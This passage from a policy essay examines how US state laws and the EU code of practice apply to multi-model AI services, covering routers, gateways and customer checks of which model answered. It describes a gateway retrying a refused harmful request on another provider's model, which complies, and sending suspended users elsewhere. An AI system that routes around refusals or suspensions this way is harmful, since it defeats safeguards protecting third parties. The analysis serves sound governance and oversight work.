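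The laws also cover a narrow range of hazards. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Bad advice to a person in crisis is far below that threshold. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it may not include an attack that a person carries out with an exploit from a model. The example fleet could therefore fail both of its safety goals without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

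The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by showing that a weaker model gives the same answer. On this point, the definition is stricter than Anthropic's argument after the June suspension.

Illinois will also require developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The law doesn't require the auditor to attack the service or test its fallbacks.

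The audit could still help if the developer's framework covers the fleet. All three laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and New York's penalties for failing to do so are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A promise to test every automatic switch between models would therefore become enforceable, but this also gives developers a reason to promise less.

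By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, a news site, December 2026), each would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These proposals, too, are mainly about models.

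### The European code

The safety chapter of the EU code applies to models and "not AI systems", but it requires developers to consider the systems their models are part of. Several of its measures would be useful for a fleet:

- A developer that runs its own model in a product must monitor the model as part of that product.
- Its report to the AI Office, the EU regulator, must describe the versions in use and how their risks and safeguards differ.
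- One report can cover several models if the risk assessment or safeguards for one make no sense without the others.
- The developer must keep a description of how the model fits into its AI systems, including how the software components feed into one another.

Anthropic's change to Fable's biology fallback, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, shows the difference between the two approaches. Once both models are on the market, connecting them in a new way doesn't modify either, so the state laws presumably wouldn't require a new transparency report. Under the EU code, a material change in how a model is integrated can be grounds for updating its report if the change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. The developer is the first to judge whether it does. A joint report on Fable and Opus would be a natural place to justify that judgement, by giving the share of dangerous requests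 the classifiers miss and the harm that Opus 5 could do.

The code's exemptions could leave a fallback model without close scrutiny. The code requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and the version with the fewest safeguards (Samwald et al.). If a model counts as "similarly safe or safer", developers don't have to give this access or publish a summary of the model's report. These exemptions save work on models that really are safer, provided the safety comparison includes handovers between models.

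The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Enforcement begins in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, so an old model can stay in the menu for a year before the regulator can act on it. However, a developer can't escape its duties by fine-tuning a model and renaming it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a provider's own later changes count as part of the same model's lifecycle.

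The code's incident rules cover harms that the state laws leave out. If a model's involvement led to one person's death, the developer must report it within 10 days of learning of that involvement. For serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, the limit is 15 days. The first report must identify the model and the chain of events, to the best of the developer's knowledge. A fleet operator can supply this only if it has recorded which model wrote each answer and why the router chose it.

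### Who answers for a gateway?

Responsibility is fairly clear when one company provides the whole fleet. OpenAI says that OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. Responsibility is harder to assign when a gateway mixes models from different providers.

Suppose a gateway sends a harmful request to company A's model, which refuses. The gateway treats the refusal as a poor answer and sends the request to company B's model, which complies. The harm depended on both the weak refusals of B's model and the gateway's retry rule, but company B may not know that A's model refused or that the rule exists.

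Under New York law, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). B has duties if its model is above the threshold, but the law still lets it argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

The European rules give a similar result. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. A gateway that only forwards requests uses no training compute, so it does not become the provider. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the original developer keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly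 excluded the EU market. B must describe how its model is integrated into other systems, but only as far as it knows.

The gateway, which sets the retry rule, is therefore the one company with no duties as a developer, though other laws, such as those on consumer protection or product liability, may still apply to it. It would make sense to make the gateway explicitly responsible for its routing rules, its retries and any check that has to cover every path, because no single model developer can see all the paths. Each developer would remain responsible for its model's behaviour and for telling the gateway which conditions the safety tests covered.

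Contracts already give gateways some responsibility. When OpenAI detects too much suspicious cyber activity, it may suspend access to the model and return an error marked `cyber_policy`. If the customer hasn't given each end user an identifier, the suspension can apply to the whole organisation. With identifiers, OpenAI can limit the suspension to one user, after human review and warnings. A gateway with thousands of users therefore has a strong incentive to give each one an identifier.

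The same mechanism can backfire if the gateway treats every error as an outage, because it would then automatically send users OpenAI had just cut off to another company's model. If OpenAI suspended the whole gateway, the gateway would send everyone else there too. Gateways should treat safety errors as final and retry only after ordinary failures.

### Can a customer check which model answered?

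A customer who has tested one model needs to know that the service is still using it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 120 studies of security in AI models offered as a service. It calls the relevant property service integrity, which requires that answers come from the contracted model, apart from small numerical differences, and that the bill match the tokens (pieces of text) the service processed.

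The contract for a fleet has to state when the service may switch models. If the contract promises only "our best available model", the provider can substitute a weaker model without breaching it.

Substitution is a practical concern because safety tests on an original model may not hold for an altered version. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit in which researchers compared nine companies' versions of four open-weight Llama models with Meta's originals. On 11 of 31 endpoints, the answers followed a different distribution from the original's. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money.

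The audit used model equality testing, which compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the original model. It is the only method in the survey that a customer can use alone to check service integrity. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected a typical distortion about 77% of the time. It requires the original weights, so it can't confirm the identity of a closed model like GPT-6 Sol. With a closed model, a customer can only compare current answers with earlier ones to detect changes.

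Occasional switches are much harder to detect than a full replacement. If the service sends a random 5% of requests to another model, the average difference in its answers is a twentieth as large, so a test of this kind needs roughly 20², or 400, times as many samples. If a customer could detect a full replacement with 1,000 samples, detecting the occasional switches would take about 400,000. Safety fallbacks aren't random, however, so the customer should be able to detect them with far fewer samples by sending prompts close to what the classifiers flag.

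A customer could also use LLMmap, a method from research on how attackers can identify a target model, to notice that a small model had replaced a large one. It told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when the application's instructions to the model were unknown. It identifies known versions, so a slightly altered copy might still pass.

Stronger proof of what is running requires the provider's help. Special hardware can provide an attestation, and on one generation of Nvidia chips its protected mode slows most requests by less than 7%. Cryptographic proofs exist for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but each takes up to 15 minutes, too slow for a chat. Zhou and colleagues also compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers service integrity from the customer's side.

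Until that changes, customers should request exact model versions where they can and regularly repeat a fixed set of prompts to check for changes. A model's name may not identify which model responds. OpenAI warns that the model behind an alias can change and depends on the customer's approved access, so two projects that request the same alias for cybersecurity work may get different models.

Even proof of the model's identity wouldn't show which safeguards were applied to a request. Two services can run identical weights behind different classifiers and give the same answers to every harmless prompt. A customer would have to send harmful requests to find the difference, which could get the account suspended unless the provider had agreed to the test.
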